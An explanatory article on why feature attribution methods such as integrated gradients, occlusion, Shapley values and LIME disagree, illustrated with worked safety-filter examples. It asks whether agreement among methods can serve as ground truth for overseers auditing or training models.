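# Can Disagreeing Attribution Methods Serve as Ground Truth for Overseeing Models?

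## What attribution methods compute and what ground truth would mean

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each feature of the input contributed to it. The list of scores is called an attribution. A feature can be a column of a table, a word, a token (a word fragment that a language model reads) or a region of an image. Developers use attributions to find out why a model fails, and auditors use them to look for bias. In language-model safety, researchers have used them to trace poisoned prompts and biased answers back to particular tokens, according to *Interpretation Meets Safety*, a 2025 survey by Lee, Cho and colleagues.

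Attribution methods often give different scores for the same output of the same model. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named this problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had encountered it at work. They then showed pairs of conflicting attributions to 24 data scientists, and in 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. Ground truth, meaning correct scores known from a source other than the method under test, would settle such cases, but Krishna and colleagues note that it is typically missing for deployed models.

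Suppose a safety filter reads the message "How do I kill a Python process?" and returns 1.5, where anything above zero counts as unsafe. An attribution of that output might give +3.0 to "kill", −1.0 to "process", −0.5 to "Python" and zero to the other words. The scores add up to 1.5, and they point to "kill" as the cause of the false alarm. Each score comes from comparing the message with a version in which the word is absent, so somebody has to choose an input value, called the baseline, to stand for absence. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, observe that people make the same comparison when they blame an outcome on a cause. They suggest a black image as the baseline for vision models and an all-zero embedding for text (an embedding is the vector of numbers that represents a token inside the model).

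### Five methods

In the formulas below, f is the model's output, x is the input with d features, b is the baseline, and a_j is the score of feature j.

Gradient times input is the cheapest of the five:

a_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∂f/∂x_j, with the derivative taken at x

The derivative measures how fast the output would change if feature j changed slightly, and the formula multiplies it by the feature's distance from the baseline. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the multiplication with two investments. Suppose someone puts $100,000 into the first, which returns 1.05 times the amount invested after ten years, and $1,000 into the second, which returns 10 times. The derivatives, 1.05 and 10, show that the next dollar would return more in the second. The products, $105,000 and $10,000, show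 that most of the final capital came from the first. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, use the method to divide a reward model's score for a text among its tokens, with a semantically empty token as the baseline.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, replaces the single derivative with an average:

a_j = (x_j − b_j) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x_j dα

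The computation moves the whole input along a straight line from the baseline to its actual value and averages the derivative along the way. The scores then add up exactly to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In practice, computing the average takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

Occlusion needs no derivatives:

a_j = f(x) − f(x with x_j set to b_j)

One method removes a single feature, runs the model again and records the change, which takes one extra run per feature. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant to find the words that make a language model refuse a request. It replaces each token of a harmful request with a neutral mask and measures how much the log-probability of the model's refusal shifts. It keeps only the size of the shift, so its scores do not show whether a word made refusal more or less likely.

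Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a team among its players:

a_j = Σ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S of features that leave out j

Here v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their actual values and all others sit at the baseline. Suppose we start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in a random order. The Shapley value of feature j is the average change in the output when j is switched, taken over all orders. Calculating it exactly requires the output for every subset of features, which means more than a million runs for twenty words. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) therefore proposed SHAP, a framework that includes ways to estimate the values. Its general-purpose version,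 Kernel SHAP, runs the model on a sample of subsets and estimates the Shapley values by weighted regression. SHAP also usually averages over many values of an absent feature, drawn from data, instead of using one fixed baseline as the formula above does.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model around the input and reads the scores off its coefficients:

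a = the weights w that minimise Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)², summed over sampled texts z

For text, LIME randomly chooses how many distinct words to delete, then which ones, and queries the model on the remaining text. The vector z′ marks each word as present or deleted, and π(z) gives more weight to samples close to the original. The default is 5,000 samples (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*).

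### The case where they agree

For a linear model, f(x) = w_1x_1 + … + w_dx_d + c, the first four methods give the same answer as long as they share the baseline b. The derivative with respect to x_j is w_j at every point, so gradient times input gives w_j(x_j − b_j). Integrated gradients averages this constant derivative, so it gives the same product. Occlusion changes one term of the sum from w_jx_j to w_jb_j, a difference of w_j(x_j − b_j). In the Shapley formula, every bracket has this value for every S, and the weights add up to one, so the Shapley value is also w_j(x_j − b_j).

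Ancona and colleagues prove the equivalence for gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and two further methods. They also observed it in a trained network. On film reviews, a very shallow network treated each word almost independently of its context, and all the methods they tried gave the same attributions. LIME comes close to this equivalence. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that LIME's coefficients for linear functions are proportional to the gradient, though badly chosen settings can make it miss important features. For text, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's LIME coefficient is approximately its weight in the linear model times its value in the document, which is higher when the word is frequent there and rare elsewhere.

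Even here, the scores depend on which baseline the methods share, and two baselines can give different scores that are both correct for the same model. Suppose the safety filter counts each word as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and gives "kill" a weight of 3. In a message containing "kill", the word scores 3.0 against an empty message. Against the average message, it scores 3 × (1 − 0.1) = 2.7 if one message in ten contains it. A word missing from the message can also get a score against this average. If it has a weight of 4 and appears in one message in twenty, it scores 4 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.2, because its absence makes the message look safer than average.

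So attribution methods do not inherently disagree, and when they do, the disagreement needs an explanation. The methods may have used different baselines. The model may be non-linear, in which case the formulas give different results even with the same baseline. Or one of the methods may have poorly estimated the quantity it is meant to measure, which is the only one of these explanations that involves an error in the ordinary sense.

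### Which inputs the model used, and which it should have used

To an overseer (whoever checks or trains the model), "correct scores" can mean scores that show which inputs the model used or scores that show which inputs it should have used. In the message about the Python process, the filter used "kill", but it should have used the whole phrase, which describes routine computer maintenance. An attribution that put most of its weight on "process" would look more sensible to a human reader but would be wrong about what the filter used.

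Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The attribution was useful because it showed that the classifier relied on irrelevant words, but it would have been marked wrong if judged against a list of religious vocabulary.

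Some evaluations make that mistake. In a common one for images, a person draws a box around the object, and the score is how much of the attribution falls inside. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the surroundings may also have contributed to the prediction. In their picture of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also assigned some attribution to the leaf. They could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between faults in the model, faults in the attribution method, and side effects of altering the model's inputs.

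Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) draw a related distinction with a similar name in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, where they ask how Shapley values should treat correlated features. As *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates it, scores that are true to the model credit only features the model uses, while scores that are true to the data also credit features correlated with them. Neither choice determines which features a model should use. For example, "Posting" was strongly correlated with the atheism class but was still a bad reason for the prediction.

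The distinction limits what an overseer can learn from a reference model, which is another model for the same task whose attributions are compared with those of the overseen model. The reference model's attributions describe only the reference model. If that model is known to be good, a mismatch suggests that the overseen model relies on something it should not. The mismatch cannot show that the overseen model's attribution is inaccurate, since two models may reach the same verdict from different words. Choosing a reference model is also difficult. Ribeiro and colleagues compare two classifiers for the newsgroup task, and the one with higher validation accuracy is the worse one, judging by the words it depends on.

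Getting from what a model used to what it should have used always takes an outside judgement. Liu and colleagues use masking to measure which words a model's refusals depend on. They then treat the highest-scoring words as candidate shortcuts and have another model write harmless requests containing them, so that training can break the link between word and refusal. Masking produced the list of words, but the researchers had to judge that a word like "exploit" is not a sufficient reason to refuse.

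### Methods, seeds and models as raters

Statisticians have long measured how much raters agree about the same cases, such as radiologists grading the same scans. We can measure agreement between attributions in the same way by treating methods, seeds or models as the raters. Methods are the raters when we compare occlusion with LIME on the same model and input. Seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, are the raters when we repeat the same procedure with different seeds. Models are the raters when we compare the overseen model's attribution with that of a reference model.

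Two kinds of seed need separate treatment. An explainer seed fixes the sampling inside the attribution method, such as which words LIME deletes or which feature subsets Kernel SHAP tries. Changing it doesn't change the model, so any change in the scores is noise in the estimate. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion have no such sampling, so they give the same scores every time. A training seed fixes the randomness in a training run, including the network's initial parameters, so changing it produces a different model. Two runs can in principle end with different parameters that compute the same function, in which case Sundararajan and colleagues require the attributions to be identical. If the functions differ, the attributions may also differ and still each be correct about its own model.

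Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel measurements agree. Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. For explanations, validity is usually called faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the output depended on. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kg too high is perfectly reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. Repeated weighings won't reveal the error, and neither will a second scale with the same fault. The scale can still show whether a person has lost weight, so validity depends on how the measurement is used.

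LIME can give stable scores that still depend on an arbitrary setting. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that its scores settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, which removes the noise from the explainer seed. Those values still depend on the bandwidth, which controls how quickly samples lose weight as more words go missing, and the researchers know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" would have a stable negative influence at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a stable positive one above 0.2. Kappa (agreement on categories, corrected for chance) and the intraclass correlation, or ICC (the share of variance in ratings that comes from the things rated), measure reliability.

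### Two uses and three views

How valid attribution scores must be depends on how the overseer uses them. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) proposes using attribution to monitor how a language model's failures develop during training, and to choose which tokens to emphasise in alignment training. The first use makes attribution an oversight signal, a measurement that helps someone decide whether to trust, flag or stop a model. The second makes it a training target, which a model learns to match or which shapes its reward.

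*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) describes one oversight signal, MTAG-Probe, which scores each user turn in a conversation by how much it contributed to an unsafe reply, so that an auditor can see where the conversation went wrong. Its attribution labels come from replacing pieces of the user's text with neutral wording, replaying the conversation and checking whether the reply became safer.

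In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) use the results of interpretability methods as training targets. In one task, they remove part of a prompt, such as a hint at the answer to a multiple-choice question, and record what a language model does without it. They then train an explainer model to predict whether the answer will change and what the new answer will be. They describe existing interpretability techniques as "a source of ground truth" for this training. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) similarly rewards a model for predicting how its own behaviour would change after an edit to the input, and checks the prediction against the model's actual responses to the edited input.

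Auditing and training tolerate different errors in attribution scores. If every score is too high by the same amount, an auditor who reads only the five highest-scoring words still sees the same words. But a training procedure that uses each token's score as a reward could encourage the model to write more tokens.

There are three views on what an overseer should conclude when attribution methods disagree. The first is that scores that stay stable under a change of method, seed or reference model are more likely to be right, and scores that don't are a warning. The second is that the methods answer different questions, so two conflicting attributions can both be correct and the overseer has to decide which question matters. The third is that only interventions can supply ground truth, however many attributions agree, because changing the input and observing the output shows what a model depends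 on.

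## The view that agreement earns trust

Scientists trust a result more when a different kind of experiment reproduces it. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) applies the same principle to attributions. If one method contradicts all the others, that method, the majority or all of them may be wrong, but the paper argues that the majority is more likely to be faithful. This is attractive for an overseer, who can measure agreement without knowing the correct scores.

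Some recent tools already treat agreement between methods as a reason for trust. *EEG-Xplain* (2026), a framework for explaining models of brain recordings, ranks the recording channels by importance under each method and uses the average rank correlation between methods to measure robustness. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement as a reason for confidence and disagreement as a reason for care, but warns that agreement does not make the model correct or fair. For example, five methods may all correctly attribute the false alarm about the Python process to the word "kill", even though the filter was wrong to flag it.

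### The convergence argument in numbers

Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 tokens in some messages matter to the model's output, and each attribution method flags 70% of the tokens that matter and 20% of the rest. Each method then flags 700 tokens that matter and 600 that don't, so a single flag is right 54% of the time. The table shows what happens when we keep only the tokens that several methods flag.

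| Methods that flag the token | Flagged tokens that matter | Flagged tokens that don't | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 700 | 600 | 54% |
| Two, independent | 490 | 120 | 80% |
| Three, independent | 343 | 24 | 93% |
| Two or three that err together | 700 | 600 | 54% |

Independence here means that one method's flag does not make another's more likely, either among tokens that matter or among tokens that don't. Each independent flag then multiplies the odds that the token matters by 0.7/0.2, or 3.5. When three methods that are each not much better than a coin toss all flag the same token, they can be right more than nine times in ten.

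Disagreement is also informative. If one method flags a token and a second, independent one doesn't, the token has a 30% chance of mattering, barely above the initial 25%. If two flag it and a third doesn't, the chance is 60%. But requiring all three to agree misses most of the tokens that matter, since all three flag only 343 of those 1,000.

The gain disappears if the methods make the same errors, because the second and third flags then repeat the first. Partial dependence also greatly reduces it. If the second method copies the first on a random half of the tokens and is independent on the rest, two flags on the same token are right 62% of the time instead of 80%.

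### How researchers build a consensus

The simplest way to combine attributions is to average them. Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, imagine that a true explanation exists and show that:

average error of the methods = error of the averaged attribution + disagreement among the methods

Error is the squared distance from the true explanation, and disagreement is the methods' average squared distance from their averaged attribution. Suppose a word's true score is 3 and two methods give it 2 and 5. Their errors are 1 and 4, which average 2.5. Their mean score of 3.5 has an error of only 0.25, and the difference of 2.25 is their disagreement. If both methods had given 5, averaging would not have reduced the error. So averaging helps most when the methods disagree, and it cannot remove an error they all share. It is also guaranteed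 only to do at least as well as the typical method, not the best one. With scores of 3 and 5, the average is worse than the first method alone.

Rieger and Hansen tested the average on five image networks by removing the highest-scored regions first and measuring how far the output fell. The average matched or beat every individual method on all five. Its lead over the best individual method was largest on ResNet101, where it scored 81.1 against 77.8, and the two tied on ResNet50. The best individual method varied by network, so with the average the user didn't have to guess which one to choose. The average was also harder to manipulate. When an attacker altered images to make their attributions resemble a chosen target, the overlap with the target's top tenth of pixels rose by 0.24 for the average and by 0.40 to 0.49 for individual methods.

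Averaging attribution methods does not always beat the best single method. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) measures infidelity, the squared gap between the scores assigned to an image region and the change in output when that region is blurred. On the DenseNet121 network, the best single method had an infidelity of 2.604 and the plain average 2.661. The paper's own combination reached 2.390 by choosing separate weights for each image. To find the weights, the researchers blurred 50 random regions and checked which mixture of methods best predicted the effect, then tested that mixture on 200 new regions. This is a good way to combine methods, but it is weak evidence for trusting agreement, because the weights come from changing the input and observing the output.

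Another approach varies how many tokens each method selects. Most comparisons use the same number of top tokens, k, for every sentence, which can separate two tokens with nearly equal scores or include tokens that hardly matter. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) instead select a token if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the sentence's mean. Take six tokens with scores of 0.1, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. A fixed k of 2 selects the second and third. Their rule selects the second and fifth, because the third scores lower than the second, which is next to it.

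They tested the rule on six attribution methods and a small language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To measure agreement between two methods, they scored each token 1 if both methods selected it and 0.5 if only one did, then averaged the scores over all selected tokens. The average ranges from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical lists. The peak rule mainly increased agreement for integrated gradients and gradient times input, the two methods that had agreed least with the others. For gradient times input, agreement was 0.10 higher than with a fixed k of 1 but only 0.02 higher than with a fixed k of 4. Neither method showed a gain over fixed values of k above 5.

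Longer lists overlap more by chance, so even these gains need a check. The peak rule selected 7.3 tokens per sentence for integrated gradients, while human annotators highlighted about four. Kamp and colleagues (2024) compared each method with a shuffled copy of its own scores. Integrated gradients agreed with its shuffled copy at 0.60 and with the other methods at only 0.58 to 0.59. Raising the threshold to the mean of the positive scores cut its list to about 3.5 tokens, and all six methods then agreed with each other more than with their shuffled copies.

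They also found that some of the disagreement was superficial. In a phrase such as "the ships", one method often picked the article and another the noun. Counting whole phrases instead of tokens raised average agreement from 0.61 to 0.69, while the level expected by chance rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. An overseer who wants to know which part of a message caused a refusal may not care whether a method picks "the" or "ships", but in other tasks the exact word the model used could matter a great deal.

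A majority of good models can also agree on a feature ranking that has no basis in how the data were generated. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on data from a formula in which the first two features play exactly the same role. At an input where the two had equal values, the average attribution was 3.90 for the first and 4.65 for the second. Four of the networks ranked the second feature higher, but the fifth had the second-lowest test error. Laberge and colleagues therefore make only the claims that hold for every model with low enough error. In this example, they could say that both features mattered more than the third, but not which of the two mattered more.

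They also applied the rule to house prices. For the cheapest house in the data, in all the good models, poor materials and a very small first floor lowered the predicted price most. The models differed on whether having no garage lowered it at all, although a single model's attribution gave it a clearly negative score. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) pools importance over resampled datasets as well as over good models, because the set of good models changes with the sample. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) also aggregates attributions from several models to make explanations more trustworthy.

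This kind of consensus suits a researcher who wants to learn about house prices. It is less useful to an overseer checking one deployed model, because that model may depend on something no other good model uses. The unanimity rule would leave out that dependence, which may be what the overseer is looking for.

### Fused maps as prompts for a segmenter

In *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, Somani and Prasad (2025) tested fusion on image segmentation, a task where mistakes are easy to see. Segmentation models outline objects pixel by pixel, and labelling every pixel by hand is expensive. Developers therefore often train an image classifier on simple labels such as "aeroplane" and use its attributions as rough outlines. But the classifier may recognise an aeroplane by its wings, so its attribution can leave out the rest of the plane.

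The researchers applied nine attribution methods to one classifier. They measured overlap as the area two maps share divided by the total area they cover. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, draws coarse heatmaps from a network's convolutional layers. On Pascal VOC, a standard set of photographs, its overlap with LIME was often below 0.4. For two regions of equal size, an overlap of 0.4 means that each leaves out 43% of the other.

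They then fused several maps for each image, giving more weight to maps that overlapped with the running fusion, had a similar distribution of scores and concentrated their scores in few places. From the fused map, they took points that were probably on the object and points that were probably background, and passed them to SAM2, a general-purpose segmentation model, which drew the final outline. On Pascal VOC, the outlines had a mean overlap of 78.4% with the correct ones, close to the 79.4% of a model trained on full pixel labels. Fusion beat the best single method by at least five percentage points, so the result was not due to SAM2 alone.

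Somani and Prasad nevertheless credit SAM2 with correcting and extending the noisy maps, and they call agreement a "stability proxy", not ground truth. It's hard to tell how large the correction was, because the fused map already scores 0.78 on Pascal VOC in their comparison of attribution maps, almost the same as the final outlines. Weighting maps by consensus can also give too little weight to the one method that is doing well. On underwater photographs in the same comparison, the fused map scored 0.55, while Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored 0.74 alone.

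The experiment also measures how well the maps outline objects, not how faithful they are. A map that shows only the aeroplane's wings can be faithful and still make a poor outline. The 78.4% result shows that fused attributions can help locate objects, but not that the classifier used the regions on which the methods agreed.

### When methods share their errors

The main objection to this view is that attribution methods are not independent of one another. Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP all run the model on inputs with features missing. If the model behaves strangely on broken sentences, all three may wrongly attribute its prediction to the same word. Gradient times input and integrated gradients both depend on derivatives. On a linear model, four of the five methods agree perfectly whatever baseline they share, so their agreement is not evidence that the baseline was a sensible choice.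 Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that some methods may correlate by design, and say assembling a representative set is not simple.

Shared errors can even make a flag less reliable when two methods agree on it. In the 4,000-token example, if two methods find the important tokens independently but raise the same false alarms, both flag 490 tokens that matter and 600 that don't. The flags they share are then right only 45% of the time, compared with 54% for all the flags from one method.

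*AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that detect poultry disease from sound, warns that many methods and models may give a steady background noise high scores, making it look like a robust feature. If the model does use the noise, the methods describe the model correctly, as LIME did with the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier. *AGRI-Fidelity* also points out that measuring similarity does not test whether the agreement exceeds chance, the problem that the shuffled scores exposed.

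How much agreement is needed to trust an answer depends on how errors are spread across the wrong answers. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, work this out for a model that answers the same question about several drawings of the same data. If no single wrong answer ever accounts for more than half of the probability of error, the most common answer is certain to be correct once its probability exceeds one half. If one wrong answer can account for all of it, even a unanimous answer can be wrong. On the questions their models got wrong, errors were concentrated enough to put the typical threshold at about 67% to 75%. Applied to attributions, the result suggests that agreement on the top word out of twenty is stronger evidence than agreement on whether one word matters, because there are nineteen ways to be wrong instead of one. But measuring the spread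 of errors requires known answers, and it has to be measured again if someone trains the model to make its explainers agree.

Defenders of consensus can reply that independence is a matter of degree and that users can increase it by mixing different kinds of methods. Decker and colleagues concede that a weakness common to all the methods might compromise the combination, and they recommend a diverse set. In their test on 100 images, combining three gradient-based methods gave an infidelity of 2.82, combining three that perturb the input gave 2.92, and combining all six gave 2.76. This improvement is small, and it cannot rule out an error that all six share.

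They can also use agreement more modestly, to decide which cases a person should look at. The Explanation Reliability Score in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), for example, sends cases with low agreement between models to human review. Bitew, Almaw and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation*, provide some evidence that this could work. They applied Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP to 2,847 image crops from blood smears. The model's predictions were right 73.8% of the time when no method supported them and 89.5% when all three did.

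However, a method counted as supporting a prediction only if its map overlapped enough with a box that an annotator had drawn around the parasite. Three methods that agreed perfectly on a spot outside the box would have counted as no support. A new blood smear has no box, so support can't be measured this way. The study also checked only whether the predictions were correct and didn't check the explanations.

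The best reply is that disagreement can be a warning even when agreement proves little. If two methods really do estimate the same quantity and give clearly different results, at least one is wrong, however many assumptions they share. An overseer can act on that without knowing how their errors are correlated.

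## The view that the methods answer different questions

On the second view, attribution methods usually estimate different quantities, so a conflict between them doesn't prove an error. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, for example, compute different things, so nobody should expect them to match. In a model small enough to work out by hand, two methods can rank the features in opposite orders even when both are calculated exactly.

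### One model with two correct rankings

Suppose a safety filter scores messages by three words, each counted as 1 when present and 0 when absent:

f = x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ + 0.3x₃

The words are "kill", "murder" and "tonight". Either of the first two adds 1 to the score, but together they still add only 1. "Tonight" always adds 0.3. A message with all three words scores 1.3, and the baseline message, which has none of them, scores 0.

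| Method | "kill" | "murder" | "tonight" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

Deleting "kill" leaves the score at 1.3 because "murder" is still there, so occlusion gives "kill" zero. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 − x₂, which is also zero when "murder" is present. Along the path that integrated gradients follows, all three inputs equal α, so the derivative is 1 − α, which averages 0.5. For the Shapley value, "kill" adds 1 only in the half of the orders where it comes before "murder", so its average is also 0.5. "Tonight" therefore ranks first under the first two methods and last under the other two, although every number in the table is exact.

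A user who wants to know which single word to delete needs occlusion, which shows that only deleting "tonight" lowers the score. Someone who has to account for the whole 1.3 needs integrated gradients or Shapley values, since occlusion leaves 1.0 of it unassigned. Gradient times input shows how much of the score would disappear if the output kept changing at its current rate all the way to the baseline. This extrapolation makes more sense for a small change in blood pressure than for a word, which is either present or absent. Each method's answer misleads a reader who is asking a different question. For example, someone who reads the Shapley values as the effects of deletion will expect deleting "kill" to lower the score by 0.5, but the score won't drop at all.

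The methods don't always pair up this way. In one of Sarpong and Commey's examples, the output is 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from zero and then flattens. At x = 1, gradient times input gives 0.03, while integrated gradients and occlusion both give 0.99. An auditor therefore can't sort the methods into fixed families and count each family as one vote.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace the methods' disagreement about the filter to its interaction, the term −x₁x₂, which neither word produces alone. They distinguish three kinds of effect. The pure effect of "kill" is 1, which is what it adds when the other words are absent. Its full effect, which occlusion measures, is what it adds when they are present. This includes the whole interaction, so it is 1 − 1 = 0. The Shapley value includes half of the interaction, so it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They prove that when two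 such measures remove features in the same way, any difference between them is a weighted sum of interactions.

The diagnosis suggests that we can reduce the disagreement by sorting the cases into groups with no interaction inside them. Among messages that contain "kill", adding "murder" changes nothing, and among the rest it always adds 1, so within each group all three effects of "murder" are the same. Herbinger and colleagues tried this on hourly bike rentals with three types of model. Splitting the data into at most eight groups cut the disagreement between full and pure effects to between 3% and 6% of its original level on held-out data. Some fall was expected because they chose the groups to minimise disagreement, but such a large fall with so few groups supports the diagnosis. They warn that smoothly changing effects may need many more groups.

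### Choices that change the answer

Changing the baseline alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose the baseline is a message that already contains "kill" and scores 1. Only 0.3 is left to explain, and all four methods attribute it to "tonight". Integrated gradients now produces the scores that occlusion gave with the original baseline, for the same model and message.

A baseline may also fail to represent absence. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that detects floods in radar images, where a replacement value can have a physical meaning. A very dark patch, for instance, can look like open water. They used only occlusion and varied the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them, such as the darkest value in the image, the average of dry land, or the same pixels in shuffled order. These settings alone produced ambiguous and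 even contradictory maps.

When features are correlated, the overseer also has to choose how to fill in a missing one. Interventional removal fills in the value without regard to the remaining features, while conditional removal uses values that are typical given those features. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index was not an input. Interventional Shapley values gave it zero credit, but conditional ones gave it some because it is correlated with waist size.

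They then tried both rules on two practical tasks. For loan applicants, they set the highest-scored features to their average values and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with interventional scores, because conditional scores can credit features that the model ignores, and changing those features doesn't affect the prediction. The second task was to find the 40 genes out of 1,000 that determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. Conditional scores found more of them, because they spread credit to informative genes that the model had left out. The better rule depended on whether the question was about the model or about the world.

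An overseer may need both kinds of score, because interventional scores show whether a lending model uses a protected attribute directly, while conditional scores can reveal that it uses an excluded attribute indirectly through correlated features. Chen and colleagues concede that a plain correlation analysis can also find such proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out that both methods have drawbacks. Conditional removal requires an additional model of how the features are related, and interventional removal gives the model combinations of feature values that may not have appeared in its training data.

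The results also depend on which unit receives a score. If we treat "kill" and "murder" as a single feature, deleting it lowers the filter's score by 1.0. Shapley values and integrated gradients also give the pair 1.0, so three of the four methods now rank it above "tonight". Gradient times input still gives it zero.

### When two methods truly disagree

Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol with four steps for anyone who finds two conflicting attributions:

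1. Check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units.
2. Compare their baselines and their rules for removing features.
3. Measure the approximation error of each method against a run with a larger budget, such as more samples or more integration steps.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three steps have not explained the difference.

This order is sensible because the early checks take little effort and can account for many conflicts. But the protocol would give the wrong result for the filter. Occlusion and Shapley values explain the same filter output, using the same words, baseline and removal rule, with no approximation error. The fourth step would therefore count their conflict as substantive, although neither method is wrong. The protocol also needs to check which other words are present when a method removes one. Occlusion removes "kill"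 only from the complete message, while the Shapley value averages the effect of removing it over every combination of the other words.

Sarpong and Commey also go too far in the other direction when they state as a principle that disagreement under different choices reflects the choices and not the model. In the filter, occlusion and Shapley values differ on "kill" only because the model treats "kill" and "murder" as substitutes. Without that interaction, both methods would give "kill" a 1. An overseer who sees 0 from occlusion and 0.5 from Shapley values learns that another word can keep the model's score up after "kill" is removed. So a disagreement with a known cause can be informative even when it reveals no error.

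### Simulations with known effects

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, tested this view on artificial data whose formula they knew. In their first example, the outcome was X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, and X₂ averaged 2. In a typical case, X₂ therefore contributes about 2 compared with zero and about nothing compared with its average. Integrated gradients, applied to a network trained on 2,000 cases, gave the first answer with a baseline of zero and the second with a baseline of average values. Plain gradients, which are not multiplied by the input, gave X₂ a score close to 1 in every case, because the outcome rises by 1 for each unit increase in X₂.

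They then simulated many datasets with twelve features each, trained networks on them and correlated each method's scores with the true effects. The correlations were strong for most methods when they centred the numerical features and gave every category its own column. Gradient times input did worse when the effects were non-linear, and the correlations for plain gradients on numerical features scattered around zero. But plain gradients did very well in another simulation, where the task was to find which 10 of 20 features mattered. When the effects were linear, plain gradients separated these features from the rest almost perfectly. So a method can show whether a model uses a feature at all even if it fails to show how much that feature contributed to one prediction.

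Koenen and Wright concluded that different baselines cause most of the disagreement. But their data had no interactions or correlated features, the causes of the disagreements in the filter and the mortality model, so they could hardly have reached any other conclusion. Their correlations are unaffected by any constant that a method adds to all its scores for one feature, although such a constant can change which feature ranks first in a single case. They also judged the methods against the formula that generated the data, so a method that accurately described a network's mistakes would have scored worse than one that missed them.

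### The added ambiguity in generated text

A classifier produces one output for each input, but a language model predicts each token separately, and every token it writes becomes an input to the next prediction. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The French words before "noir" deserve much of the credit if the question is what made it a likely next word, but the answer is "black" if the question is which English word accounts for it. Integrated gradients can produce either answer, depending on whether the French words are allowed to receive scores.

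Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a contract that specifies the score it explains, what stays fixed, the output, the process that generates the output, and the features that may receive credit. To see how much these choices matter, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a language model's short answers to 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens could receive credit, 29% of it went to the part of the answer already written and 25% to the question. Most of the rest went to tokens that mark the format of the chat. When only the prompt could receive credit, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and the two lists of top five tokens had an average overlap of 0.56.

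Even switching from a token's probability to its logarithm changed how the attribution ranked the words in the prompt. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.47, although both quantities put the possible next tokens in the same order. The logit, the raw score that a model computes before converting it to a probability, gave a third ranking. If a word in the prompt raises the logits of all possible next tokens equally, it gets credit in an attribution of the logit but none in an attribution of the probability, because the probability depends only on the differences between logits.

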